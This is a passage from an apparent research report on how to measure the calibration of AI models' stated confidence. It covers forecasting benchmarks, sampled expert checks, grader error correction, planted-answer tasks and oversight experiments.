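ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that are still open. Half the questions come from prediction platforms and half from public data series. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This was about four months earlier than the institute had projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap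 on Human Superforecasters*. The human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

Results on Metaculus are similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was about 20 points. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

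These rankings reward calibration and discrimination together, so equal scores don't establish equal calibration. On ForecastBench, systems can also get their calibration from other people's forecasts, because the questions taken from prediction platforms come with a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a system would score by submitting that price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, copying the price scores 70.9. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons.

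The markets had also nearly settled many of the questions, with half priced within five points of 0% or 100%. A system that copies such prices will look about as well calibrated as the market, but a new proof has no market price to copy. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* used a similar baseline on 400 backtested ForecastBench questions, taking the crowd's estimate where there was one and a historical frequency elsewhere. Only the paper's own method significantly beat this baseline.

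### Finished experiments with unpublished results

Forecasts about politics and car sales differ greatly from most research questions. Forecasts of the results of scientific experiments resemble those questions more closely, and a researcher who has finished an experiment but not published it can score a forecast immediately.

BrainBench, published in 2024 by a team led by Xiaoliang Luo and Bradley Love, was an early step in this direction. Each item showed two versions of a neuroscience abstract, the original and one with altered results. Language models at the time picked the original about 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts. The models were also more accurate when they assigned very different probabilities to the two texts. The size of that difference therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is not a stated probability of being right. The original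 abstracts had also already been published, so the test's design could not rule out that the models had seen them in training.

In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments, some with unpublished results. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and 0.90 for the unpublished studies. But doubling every predicted effect would leave the correlation unchanged, so it cannot show whether the predictions were the right size, let alone whether the model's confidence in them was well calibrated.

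In a proper calibration test, a model would estimate the probability that an effect exceeds a stated size for each of a few hundred finished experiments from many laboratories. The test should include experiments that found no effect. Otherwise, a model could do well by predicting an effect every time, because journals prefer to publish positive results.

### Uncertainty about the world and about one's own reasoning

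A forecaster's uncertainty is mostly about the world. Even someone who reasons perfectly from all the evidence available in October may only be able to give an event in November a 70% chance. But someone who reasoned perfectly could tell from a mathematical proof itself whether it was valid, so a solver's uncertainty about a proof is mostly about whether it has made a mistake.

A model can therefore be well calibrated on forecasts and badly overconfident about proofs. Take a model that makes a serious reasoning mistake in 20% of its answers and ignores this possibility. Sound reasoning gives an answer about the future that is right 70% of the time, and mistaken reasoning gives one that is right half the time. The model states 70% confidence and is right

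$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 66\%$$

of the time. It is overconfident by only 4 points, which few forecasting tests could detect. With proofs, the same model would state 100% confidence and be right 80% of the time.

This problem gets worse as proofs get longer. If each page of the 300-page proof from the first section has an independent 1 in 3,000 chance of containing a fatal error, the proof has a 90% chance of being correct. If the chance per page is 1 in 1,000, that falls to 74%. For the model's confidence in the proof to be right, its estimate of its own error rate has to be very precise, and forecasting elections or inflation provides almost no practice at this.

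Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that forecasting agents sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning. But it attributes their main advantage over people to how quickly they can research historical base rates and analyse data in detail. A new kind of proof has no obvious base rate, since nobody knows how often similar proofs by the same model are correct.

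Good calibration on forecasts is reasonable evidence that a model can turn incomplete information into probabilities and does not treat every likely event as certain. This calibration should carry over best to research questions that further thought cannot settle and that resemble many earlier cases with known outcomes, such as whether a drug will succeed in its final trial or whether another laboratory will replicate a published finding. In both cases, a model can start from the success rate of similar trials or studies and adjust it for the details.

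Calibration on one type of forecasting question may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Causal questions are harder still, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The institute is studying these with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. This lets them check causal forecasts, but only about events in the game.

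Good calibration on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence of good calibration on questions that resolve in 2050, because slow trends will have had time to change the base rates by then. Turtel and colleagues used questions that resolve within 90 days, and those in KalshiBench and Bosse and colleagues' set also resolved within a few months.

Forecasts about AI show that many forecasters can err in the same direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. A single 5% event does not prove bad calibration. The repeated errors may also be one large error, because progress on different tasks is correlated, as are the answers to questions about one election. But a model that is well calibrated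 on general news could still share this bias, and questions about future AI systems are among those for which people most want a reliable probability.

A research question can have a resolution date and still be unlike a typical forecast. "Will referees accept this proof by March?" has a clear outcome, but if the model wrote the proof, most of the uncertainty is about whether it made a mistake. Adding such questions to forecasting benchmarks would therefore be useful. If a model were well calibrated on elections but overconfident about referees' verdicts on its own proofs, evaluators would have direct evidence that its forecasting record does not apply to its mathematics.

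## Expert checks on a sample of answers to unsolved problems

Forecasts and sealed proofs supply labels for questions other than the target questions, so calibration measured with them may not carry over to those. An evaluator can avoid this doubt for unsolved problems whose proposed solutions experts can verify, even if slowly and at great expense. She cannot pay them to check every answer, so she has them check a random sample of the model's answers to the target questions.

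The evaluator starts by running the model on every problem and recording an answer and a confidence for each, including attempts that look hopeless. She then groups the answers by confidence and draws a random sample from each group, because a single sample from the whole set could include very few answers at the rarer confidence levels. If the model gives 90% confidence to 400 answers and 30% to 40, a random sample of 66 from all 440 will include only about six of the 40. The experts should not see the confidence, since they may be less suspicious of a proof if they know the model gave it 99%.

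Suppose experts check 60 of the 400 answers at 90% and find 48 right. The estimated accuracy is $\hat p = 0.8$. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of such a share:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 68% to 88%. The stated confidence of 90% is above this range, so the model is overconfident at this level, by 2 to 22 percentage points. A calibrated model would get 48 or fewer right in only about 1.5% of such samples. The 60 answers were a random sample of all 400, so the estimate also applies to the other 340.

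### How many answers to check

The evaluator in the example could easily have missed the overconfidence. If the true accuracy is 80%, a sample of 60 reveals it only about 68% of the time. To detect it four times out of five, when the stated confidence is $c$ and the true accuracy is $a$, the evaluator needs roughly

$$n \approx \left( \frac{1.96\sqrt{c(1-c)} + 0.84\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{c-a} \right)^2$$

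checks. For answers given at 90% confidence this comes to:

| True accuracy | Gap in points | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 24 |
| 75% | 15 | 40 |
| 80% | 10 | 85 |
| 85% | 5 | 315 |
| 88% | 2 | 1,850 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many checks. In First Proof's third batch, thirty experts spent two days on 45 submissions, or about one and a third expert-days per submission. At that rate, the 85 checks needed to detect a ten-point gap would take about 113 expert-days for one model at one confidence level. Longer proofs would take more time.

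Very high confidence takes the most expert checks to test. If experts check $n$ answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. An evaluator would need about 300 checks with no errors to conclude that answers marked 99% are right at least 99% of the time.

Small samples also inflate the ECE, as they did in the 25-question forecasting tests, so it is better to report an interval for each confidence level.

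### Correcting for graders who make mistakes

So far the experts' verdicts have been perfect. Real graders sometimes reject right answers and accept wrong ones. A grader's sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is $a$, the share of answers the grader accepts is

$$r = a \cdot \text{sens} + (1-a)(1-\text{spec}),$$

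and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{r + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}.$$

Suppose a grader with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70 accepts 80% of the answers. The true accuracy is then 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. Out of 100 answers, 77 are right and the grader accepts 73 of them, along with 7 of the 23 wrong ones.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel, but on very hard problems they don't. If only 20% of the answers are right, the same grader accepts 43% of all answers. When most answers are wrong, the result depends mainly on how many wrong answers the grader accepts.

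The correction also widens the interval, because it divides the sampling error by 0.65. If the grader accepts 48 of 60 answers, the interval for the true accuracy runs from about 59% to 90%. The corrected estimate is further from the stated 90% than the uncorrected one, but the evidence against 90% is weaker. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and no number of checks can reveal the true accuracy.

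The formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate at every confidence level, but a model's most confident wrong answers may be its most convincing ones. If specificity is 0.70 on average but only 0.50 for answers given with 90% confidence, the true accuracy at that level is 67%, and an evaluator who uses the average will overstate it by 10 points.

### Finding out how often a grader is wrong

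To measure specificity, the evaluator needs answers she knows are wrong, which are hard to find for unsolved problems. She can measure it on solved problems instead, but then she must make the transfer assumption about the grader as well.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, faced this problem with 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They built automatic graders, called validators, that prompt language models in several stages. In one stage, the model reconstructs the question from the answer. In another, it looks for errors of fact and logic, and in a third, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The validator accepts only answers that pass every stage.

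Since the 500 unsolved questions have no answer key, Nie and colleagues measured the validators' errors on Humanity's Last Exam. The most precise validator combined two models. Its published scores imply that it accepted 40 of 500 exam answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected 49 other right answers. Its sensitivity was therefore 25% and its specificity 94%. A version that used only OpenAI's model o3 had a sensitivity of 34% and a specificity of 89%.

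These error rates are too uncertain to correct the pass rate on the unsolved questions, where the most successful model passed validation 15% of the time. With the o3 version's error rates, a 15% pass rate implies that 16% of the answers are right. But if the validator wrongly accepts 15% of bad answers to unsolved questions, instead of the 11% it accepted on the exam, all the answers could be wrong. Nie and colleagues found similar validator accuracy on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers. This is encouraging, but 30 questions are too few to rule out a four-point difference, and people had already answered all of them, unlike the unsolved ones.

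Human experts then reviewed the 144 answers that had passed the validator. They were able to check 91 and found 10 correct. If none of the other 53 were correct, 7% of the passing answers would be correct, and if all of them were, 44% would be. The 11% rate among the 91 is not a safe estimate for the rest, because the 91 were the answers experts could check rather than a random sample. Reviewing only passing answers also could not show how many correct answers the validator had rejected. On the exam, it had rejected most of the correct answers.

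High agreement between a validator and human reviewers can also be misleading. On a set of 25 questions, both rejected every answer from three of the four models, so their agreement was 100%. For the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, they agreed on 92% of the answers, but the validator accepted three and the humans accepted only one.

Referee reports are a better source of known errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the reports on First Proof's second batch into a test for graders, with 16 proofs and 24 errors marked by experts. They also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. Their grader has a language model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its premises and conclusion, and check every module separately. At every level of precision, it found more of the errors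 than a model that read the original proof in one pass. Running the grader several times and rejecting a proof if any run finds an error catches more flawed proofs but also rejects more correct ones.

However, 24 errors are too few to estimate specificity precisely. If a grader finds 17 of them, and each error is treated as a separate faulty proof, its specificity could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. If the grader also accepts 80% of new answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95, the corrected accuracy is between 67% and 81%, before allowing for sampling error in the 80%. The collection of papers is larger, but it contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so finding a real error that everyone missed counts as a false alarm.

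Without some answers already known to be wrong, an evaluator can see that graders disagree but cannot tell which to believe. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven systems 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics and had four language models judge the submissions. The judges rated 15, 13, 9 and 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 82 submissions as complete solutions. The most generous judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which was also the strictest judge of all five systems from other companies. This may be bias, since Nie and colleagues had found that models overrate answers from their own developer's models, but GPT-5.6 Sol may also be the best judge of the four.

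An evaluator could take proofs that a computer has verified, introduce a known error into a step of each, and give them to the referees along with the model's answers. The share of altered proofs that the referees reject would be an estimate of their specificity on research-level work. The estimate would probably be too high, because a deliberate error is likely to be easier to spot than one that the model made and did not catch.

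### Partly correct answers

A grader also has to decide what counts as correct, and that decision can reverse a finding about calibration. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature*, used a language model to track about 2,000 open problems in database research and AI. For each problem with relevant papers, the model read up to eight abstracts, judged whether a paper solved, refuted, advanced or restated the problem or was unrelated to it, and gave its confidence. It chose "solves" or "refutes" 41 times. One of the researchers, with help from a model, checked all 41 verdicts against the titles and abstracts and found nine correct, 30 partly correct and two wrong.

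For the AI problems, average confidence was 0.73 for answers that experts judged correct, 0.60 for those judged partly correct and 0.40 for the only one judged wrong. The figures for the database problems were almost the same. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru call confidence "mildly informative" and do not treat this as a calibration result, which is sensible with so few verdicts.

The model's confidence averaged about 62% over all 41 verdicts. If partly correct verdicts count as wrong, 22% were right and the model was overconfident by 40 points. If they count as right, 95% were right and it was underconfident by 33 points. The stricter standard seems more appropriate, since many of the partly correct verdicts treated a special case as the whole problem or took the failure of current methods as proof that something is impossible. But evaluators should specify the standard when they ask the model for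 its confidence, including whether a proof that needs minor repairs counts as correct.

The check covered every "solves" and "refutes" verdict but none of the roughly 3,360 others, so it could not show how many solved problems the model had overlooked, or even put an upper limit on the number. Checking a random sample of the other verdicts would have given a loose limit. If a sample of 300 had contained no overlooked solutions, there could still be up to about 34 in the whole set.

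### What happened to OpenAI's manuscripts

The checks on the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 did not use a random sample. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the same figure and adds that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and repaired 14 others.

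OpenAI does not appear to have published a confidence for any individual manuscript. It gave a general warning that results without a Lean proof could contain issues, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even a complete set of verdicts on the manuscripts would therefore measure the model's accuracy but not its calibration.

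The Lean proofs are also weak evidence of how accurate the other 58% of results are. Only true results can be formally proved, so any wrong results must be among that 58%. Suppose 316 of the 372 main results (85%) are right, and 156 of these have Lean proofs. The 216 results without Lean proofs would then include 160 right ones and 56 wrong ones, so their accuracy would be 74%.

A Lean proof may also differ from the manuscript it accompanies. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, but an auditor would still have to read the written proof to know whether it is right.

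Mathematicians who read the manuscripts choose them by interest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own area of number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Such choices can bias the error rate in either direction. Let $e$ be the true share of wrong manuscripts, and let wrong manuscripts be $k$ times as likely as right ones to get a careful reading. The share of wrong manuscripts among those checked is then

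$$\frac{k e}{k e + (1-e)}.$$

If the true error rate is 10%, readers who choose suspicious claims to check might have $k = 3$ and find errors in 25% of what they check. Readers who avoid long and obscure arguments, where mistakes may be more common, might have $k = 1/3$ and find errors in under 4%. Checking more manuscripts in the same way would make both figures more precise but would not bring them closer to 10%.

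The newsletter thezvi argues that the model's own verification must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more if it weren't. This is somewhat persuasive for the famous results, which attract the most scrutiny. For the rest, the argument's strength depends on how many manuscripts people have read carefully. Suppose 400 manuscripts have no formal proof. Readers would have found three errors if 120 manuscripts were seriously wrong and they had carefully checked one in twenty, noticing half of the errors there. They would also have found three if only four were wrong and they had checked all 400, noticing three quarters of the errors.

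Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit at OpenAI found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. An internal audit could provide evidence about the other manuscripts if OpenAI disclosed how many it checked and how it chose them.

OpenAI chose which results to publish before any of these checks. In August 2026 it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of ten results, and Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. For the October release, OpenAI gave the number of problems it had posed but did not publish the failed attempts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked for the unsolved problems, according to Infobae. For calibration, the attempts and the model's confidence in them also matter.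 If the model had also been 90% sure of hundreds of proofs that OpenAI discarded as wrong, it would look much better calibrated on the published manuscripts than it was.

A random audit of this material is still possible. OpenAI could have the model state its confidence in every attempt, using the same procedure each time, and let an independent group draw the sample. The group should sample families instead of single manuscripts, because one error can spread through a family, as the sign error did. It could check the famous results more often than the others, as long as it set each result's chance of selection in advance and weighted each checked result by one divided by that chance. If it checked every famous result and one in ten of the others, each of the others it checked would count ten times.

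Referees probably couldn't judge some of the sampled manuscripts. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University has written that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Replacing such a manuscript with a more readable one would again select for answers people can check. Suppose experts reach a verdict on 50 of 60 sampled answers and find 42 right. Accuracy is 84% among those 50, but could be anywhere from 70% to 87% among all 60. If the experts can settle only 20 of the 60, the possible range covers two thirds of the scale from 0% to 100%, and the evaluator needs a method that works without their verdicts.

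## Synthetic tasks with hidden answers

An evaluator doesn't need experts' verdicts if she chooses the answer first and then builds a question from it. This is possible whenever the question is easy to build from the answer but the answer is hard to recover from the question. The answer key takes almost no work to produce, and she can make new questions for every model, so none of them can have leaked into its training data.

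### Building a question from its answer

Integration is a good example, because anyone can differentiate a formula by following fixed rules, but the rules for reversing the process often fail. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, had a program write a random function, differentiate it and ask for the integral of the result. One of their questions amounts to finding

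$$\int \frac{16x^3 - 42x^2 + 2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8 + 112x^7 - 204x^6 + 28x^5 - x^4 + 1}}\,dx.$$

The answer is $\sin^{-1}(4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2)$. It is easy to find once one notices that the expression under the root is 1 minus a perfect square, but the commercial programs Mathematica and Matlab did not find it. If a model writes its answer in an unfamiliar form, a computer can differentiate that answer and compare the result with the integrand in the question.

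The researcher makes the questions harder by allowing more operations in the original function. With $n$ operators drawn from $p$ kinds, and $L$ possible symbols to combine, the number of expressions is

$$E_n = C_n\, p^n\, L^{n+1},$$

where the Catalan number $C_n$ counts the ways to place the brackets. Five operators chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with 11 symbols, already give about 76 billion expressions, although many of them are equivalent. Lample and Charton allowed up to 15 operations, including functions such as sine and logarithm, and made 40 million training pairs by differentiation.

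A program can generate a logic puzzle from its solution. In *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), each puzzle describes a row of $N$ houses with $M$ attributes, such as the occupant's name and favourite drink. The program fills in the grid at random, lists clues that are true of it, and removes clues as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. Without the clues, there are $(N!)^M$ ways to fill the grid, from 4 for the smallest puzzles (two houses, two attributes) to about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ for the largest (six of each).

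Lin and colleagues made 40 puzzles at each of 25 sizes, and the same program could make far more. They also counted how often a standard solver hit a contradiction and had to backtrack, since a large puzzle can be easy if its clues settle most of the grid directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of all the puzzles but only 1% of those in the largest size group. Current models are much stronger, but a researcher can keep enlarging the grid until they fail too. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) lists similar settings for other puzzles, such as grid size and the number of given digits in Sudoku.

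For software, the researcher starts with a program that passes its tests and introduces a defect that makes at least one test fail. The model has to find and repair the defect. *SWE-Synth* (2025) has a language model rewrite parts of a program and discards unsuitable results. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to add realistic bugs to working code. In the stronger of its two versions, 94% of the tasks were usable, and models solved fewer of them than of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The supply of tasks depends on how many programs have good tests. The researcher can make the tasks harder by choosing larger programs or defects that involve several files.

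The answer key for seeded defects is incomplete, because the original program may contain bugs that nobody has noticed. If a model is 90% confident that the unaltered program has a bug, the researcher cannot safely mark that answer wrong.

### Hidden answers and unknown answers

A researcher who plants an answer hides it from the model, and can hide it from the graders, but knows it herself, whereas nobody knows the answer to an open conjecture. By building the question, she also guarantees that it has an answer of the requested kind. Someone who rules out all but one arrangement in a logic puzzle can therefore be sure that the remaining one is right. A mathematician who rules out all but one approach to proving a conjecture cannot be sure that the last one will work, because the conjecture may be false.

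If a researcher creates an integration problem by differentiating a known elementary function, the problem always has a solution in elementary functions. Many functions, even simple ones such as $e^{x^2}$, have no such integral. A model that has learned to expect a solution may therefore be well calibrated on these problems but overconfident on integrals that may not have one. To test this, the researcher can mix in functions that provably have no elementary integral and let the model answer "none".

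### Questions with a known correct confidence

An answer key normally shows only whether an answer was right, so researchers can measure calibration only over many answers. But for some questions, they can calculate the correct confidence and compare it with the model's on every item. The life-expectancy task in the section on easy-to-hard splits used life tables for this. Questions about draws from a described urn are simpler still and need no data about the world.

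Suppose urn A holds eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn B holds three red and seven blue. A coin toss decides which urn to use, and three draws with replacement give red, red and blue. The probability that they came from urn A is

$$\frac{0.8^2 \times 0.2}{0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.3^2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.128}{0.191} \approx 0.67.$$

The correct confidence in urn A is 67%, so a model that answers "urn A" with 90% confidence is overconfident by 23 points. The researcher can calculate this from a single question without knowing which urn was used. If she could only score answers as right or wrong, she would need about 18 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. The correct confidence in urn B is 33%, so she can also check the model's confidence when it picks the less likely urn.

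If the correct probability is $p$ and the model states $c$, its expected Brier score on the question is

$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term comes from the randomness of the draw, and no forecaster can reduce it. The researcher can calculate the first term directly, so this randomness does not affect the comparison between models. She can make the questions harder by adding more urns, more draws, or witnesses who sometimes misreport a colour.

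*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the correct probability a reference posterior and distinguishes it from the probability a model writes out and the probability of its wording. These can differ widely. In an example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), the evidence gave three states probabilities of 94.1%, 5.9% and 0.01%, but the model's token probabilities fell almost entirely on the second. A correction fitted on separate examples recovered much of the first state's missing probability. This single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

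Urn questions test whether a model can turn stated evidence into a probability. As with forecasts, good results don't show that it can judge its own reasoning, which is the main source of uncertainty about a proof. The researcher could test this more directly by also asking the model how likely it is to have calculated the urn probability correctly. As the calculations get longer, a well-calibrated model's confidence should fall along with its accuracy.

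### ConfidenceBench

Questions about facts the model cannot find out also seem to have a known correct confidence, which is 25% when there are four equally plausible options. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 such "unknowable" questions in a private set of 200. One is about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The other 150 are split equally between spatial reasoning, precise calculation and recall of a specific word from a well-known text.

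Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times, each time with a probability from 0 to 100. A volunteer also answered all of them, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows the volunteer, the three models with the lowest Brier scores and the five with the highest. The "constant" column gives accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the Brier score each would get by stating its overall accuracy on every question.

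| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
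| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-calibrated model, and five models do worse than random guessing at 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875. Both claims need some care because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. GPT-5 Standard has a slightly lower ECE than Claude Opus 4.6, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. And 0.1875 is an unfair standard for a model that is right 69% of the time, since it would score 0.212 even if it gave every answer a perfectly calibrated confidence of 69%. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse than it would have by giving every answer the same calibrated confidence. It is newer than several models that beat it, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

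The scoring is also lenient on refusals. When a model declined to answer, often on copyright grounds, the researchers entered a random choice with 25% confidence, which is calibrated because it matches the expected accuracy of a random choice. They did this for 18.7% of GPT-5 Nano's answers.

On the unknowable questions, models usually stated 25% but were right considerably more often. The options were apparently not equally plausible, perhaps because some kiosk colours are more common than others. A model that is right 40% of the time and states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.2625, worse than the 0.1875 of someone who guesses blindly and states 25%. The volunteer was right on 28% of these questions, but at least one of the published scores is probably wrong, because the four category scores average 66% while the reported overall score is 70.5%.

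A confidence of 25% would be exactly right only if the researcher picked the correct option at random, for example by asking which of four colours a computer drew. But that would be an easily recognised urn question. Unknowable questions are more useful when mixed with answerable ones that look similar, such as the word-recall questions. Otherwise a model could do well by stating 25% whenever a question looks obscure, which would not help with an unread proof that the model may well have got right.

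### Labels without a grader

Open-ended answers normally need a grader to decide whether they match the key, and graders make mistakes. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using answers already known to be right or wrong. It takes a multiple-choice question, such as "Climate is generally described in terms of what?", and removes the options. It then inserts one of them, such as "sand" or "local weather conditions", as if the model had written it, and measures the model's confidence in it. Methods based on token probabilities use the probability the model assigns to the inserted words. Methods based on agreement sample several answers from the model and measure how similar the inserted answer is to them.

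Liu and colleagues compared twelve confidence methods in this way, using four open models and five question sets. On one set, they also used GPT-4o-mini as a grader. With this grader, the ranking of the methods depended on the score an answer needed to count as correct. At the strictest threshold, the ranking was almost the same as the one from inserted options.

This is good evidence about discrimination but not about calibration. As the first section showed, accuracy at a given confidence level depends on the share of right answers, and here the researcher sets that share by choosing which options to insert. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the inserted options may not resemble anything the model would write. A model that easily rejects "sand" may still be confident in its own mistakes.

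### Sandwiching

Planted answers can also test the people who oversee a model. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Irving and Askell had anticipated it in 2019. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts must get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts judge the result only at the end. Like those who tried GPQA's questions, these non-experts stand in for evaluators who cannot check an answer themselves.

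Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU and questions about 5,000-word stories, for which they had only five minutes, with and without a chatbot that often made mistakes. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

| Questions | Chatbot | Average confidence | Accuracy |
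|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | no | 54% | 57% |
| Exams | yes | 80% | 75% |
| Stories | no | 38% | 49% |
| Stories | yes | 75% | 77% |

The chatbot made participants much more accurate. People working with it also beat the chatbot alone, whose best results were 66% on the exams and 67% on the stories. But on the exams, participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' votes, answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little to check them.

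The experiment was easier than real oversight in that participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Bowman and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, along with the exclusion of the best participant in each group, who had outperformed the chatbot unaided. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps its expert evaluator out of the process while a user with little software expertise works with a model to specify a program.

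The same design could test a procedure for estimating calibration. Suppose non-specialists question a model about its answers, compare them with other sources and conclude that answers given at 90% confidence are right 85% of the time. If only 70% are right according to the experts' key, the procedure overestimates accuracy by 15 percentage points. Specialists who later used it on unsolved problems would know that it had failed on questions with known answers. Success would be less informative, because the model has usually been trained on a textbook containing what the non-specialists don't know, whereas the knowledge that specialists lack may not be written down anywhere.

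### Where planted problems differ from research

The way researchers build planted questions can leave patterns in them. Lample and Charton made some integration questions by differentiating random functions, which became the answers, and others by having software integrate random functions. A network trained only on the questions made by differentiation solved 99.7% of new questions made the same way but 27.5% of those made with the software, even though they counted a question as solved if any of 50 attempts was right. Differentiation had produced long questions with short answers, while the software had produced short questions with long answers. A network trained on questions from all their generators solved 94.3% of those made with the software.

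Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, describe further gaps. Many of the generated questions differ only in their coefficients, so a large set may contain much less variety than its size suggests. Some types of integral hardly ever appear. The generators are also very unlikely to produce questions that look hard but are easy, such as the integral of

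$$\sin^2(e^{e^x}) + \cos^2(e^{e^x}),$$

which is just the integral of 1. These studies concern accuracy, but calibration is vulnerable to the same problem. If a model's accuracy depends on such patterns and its confidence does not fall when they are absent, it will be well calibrated on planted integrals and overconfident on those that come up in physics. Using several generators reduces the risk. Models may also recognise an artificial puzzle as a test, which a later section discusses.

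Planted errors can also differ from natural ones. *BugPilot* (2025) has coding agents add features to programs and collects the bugs they introduce by accident. These bugs were more varied than those in existing synthetic sets, and harder for current agents to fix. A model that is well calibrated on deliberately inserted bugs may therefore be overconfident about finding accidental errors, such as those in its own proofs.

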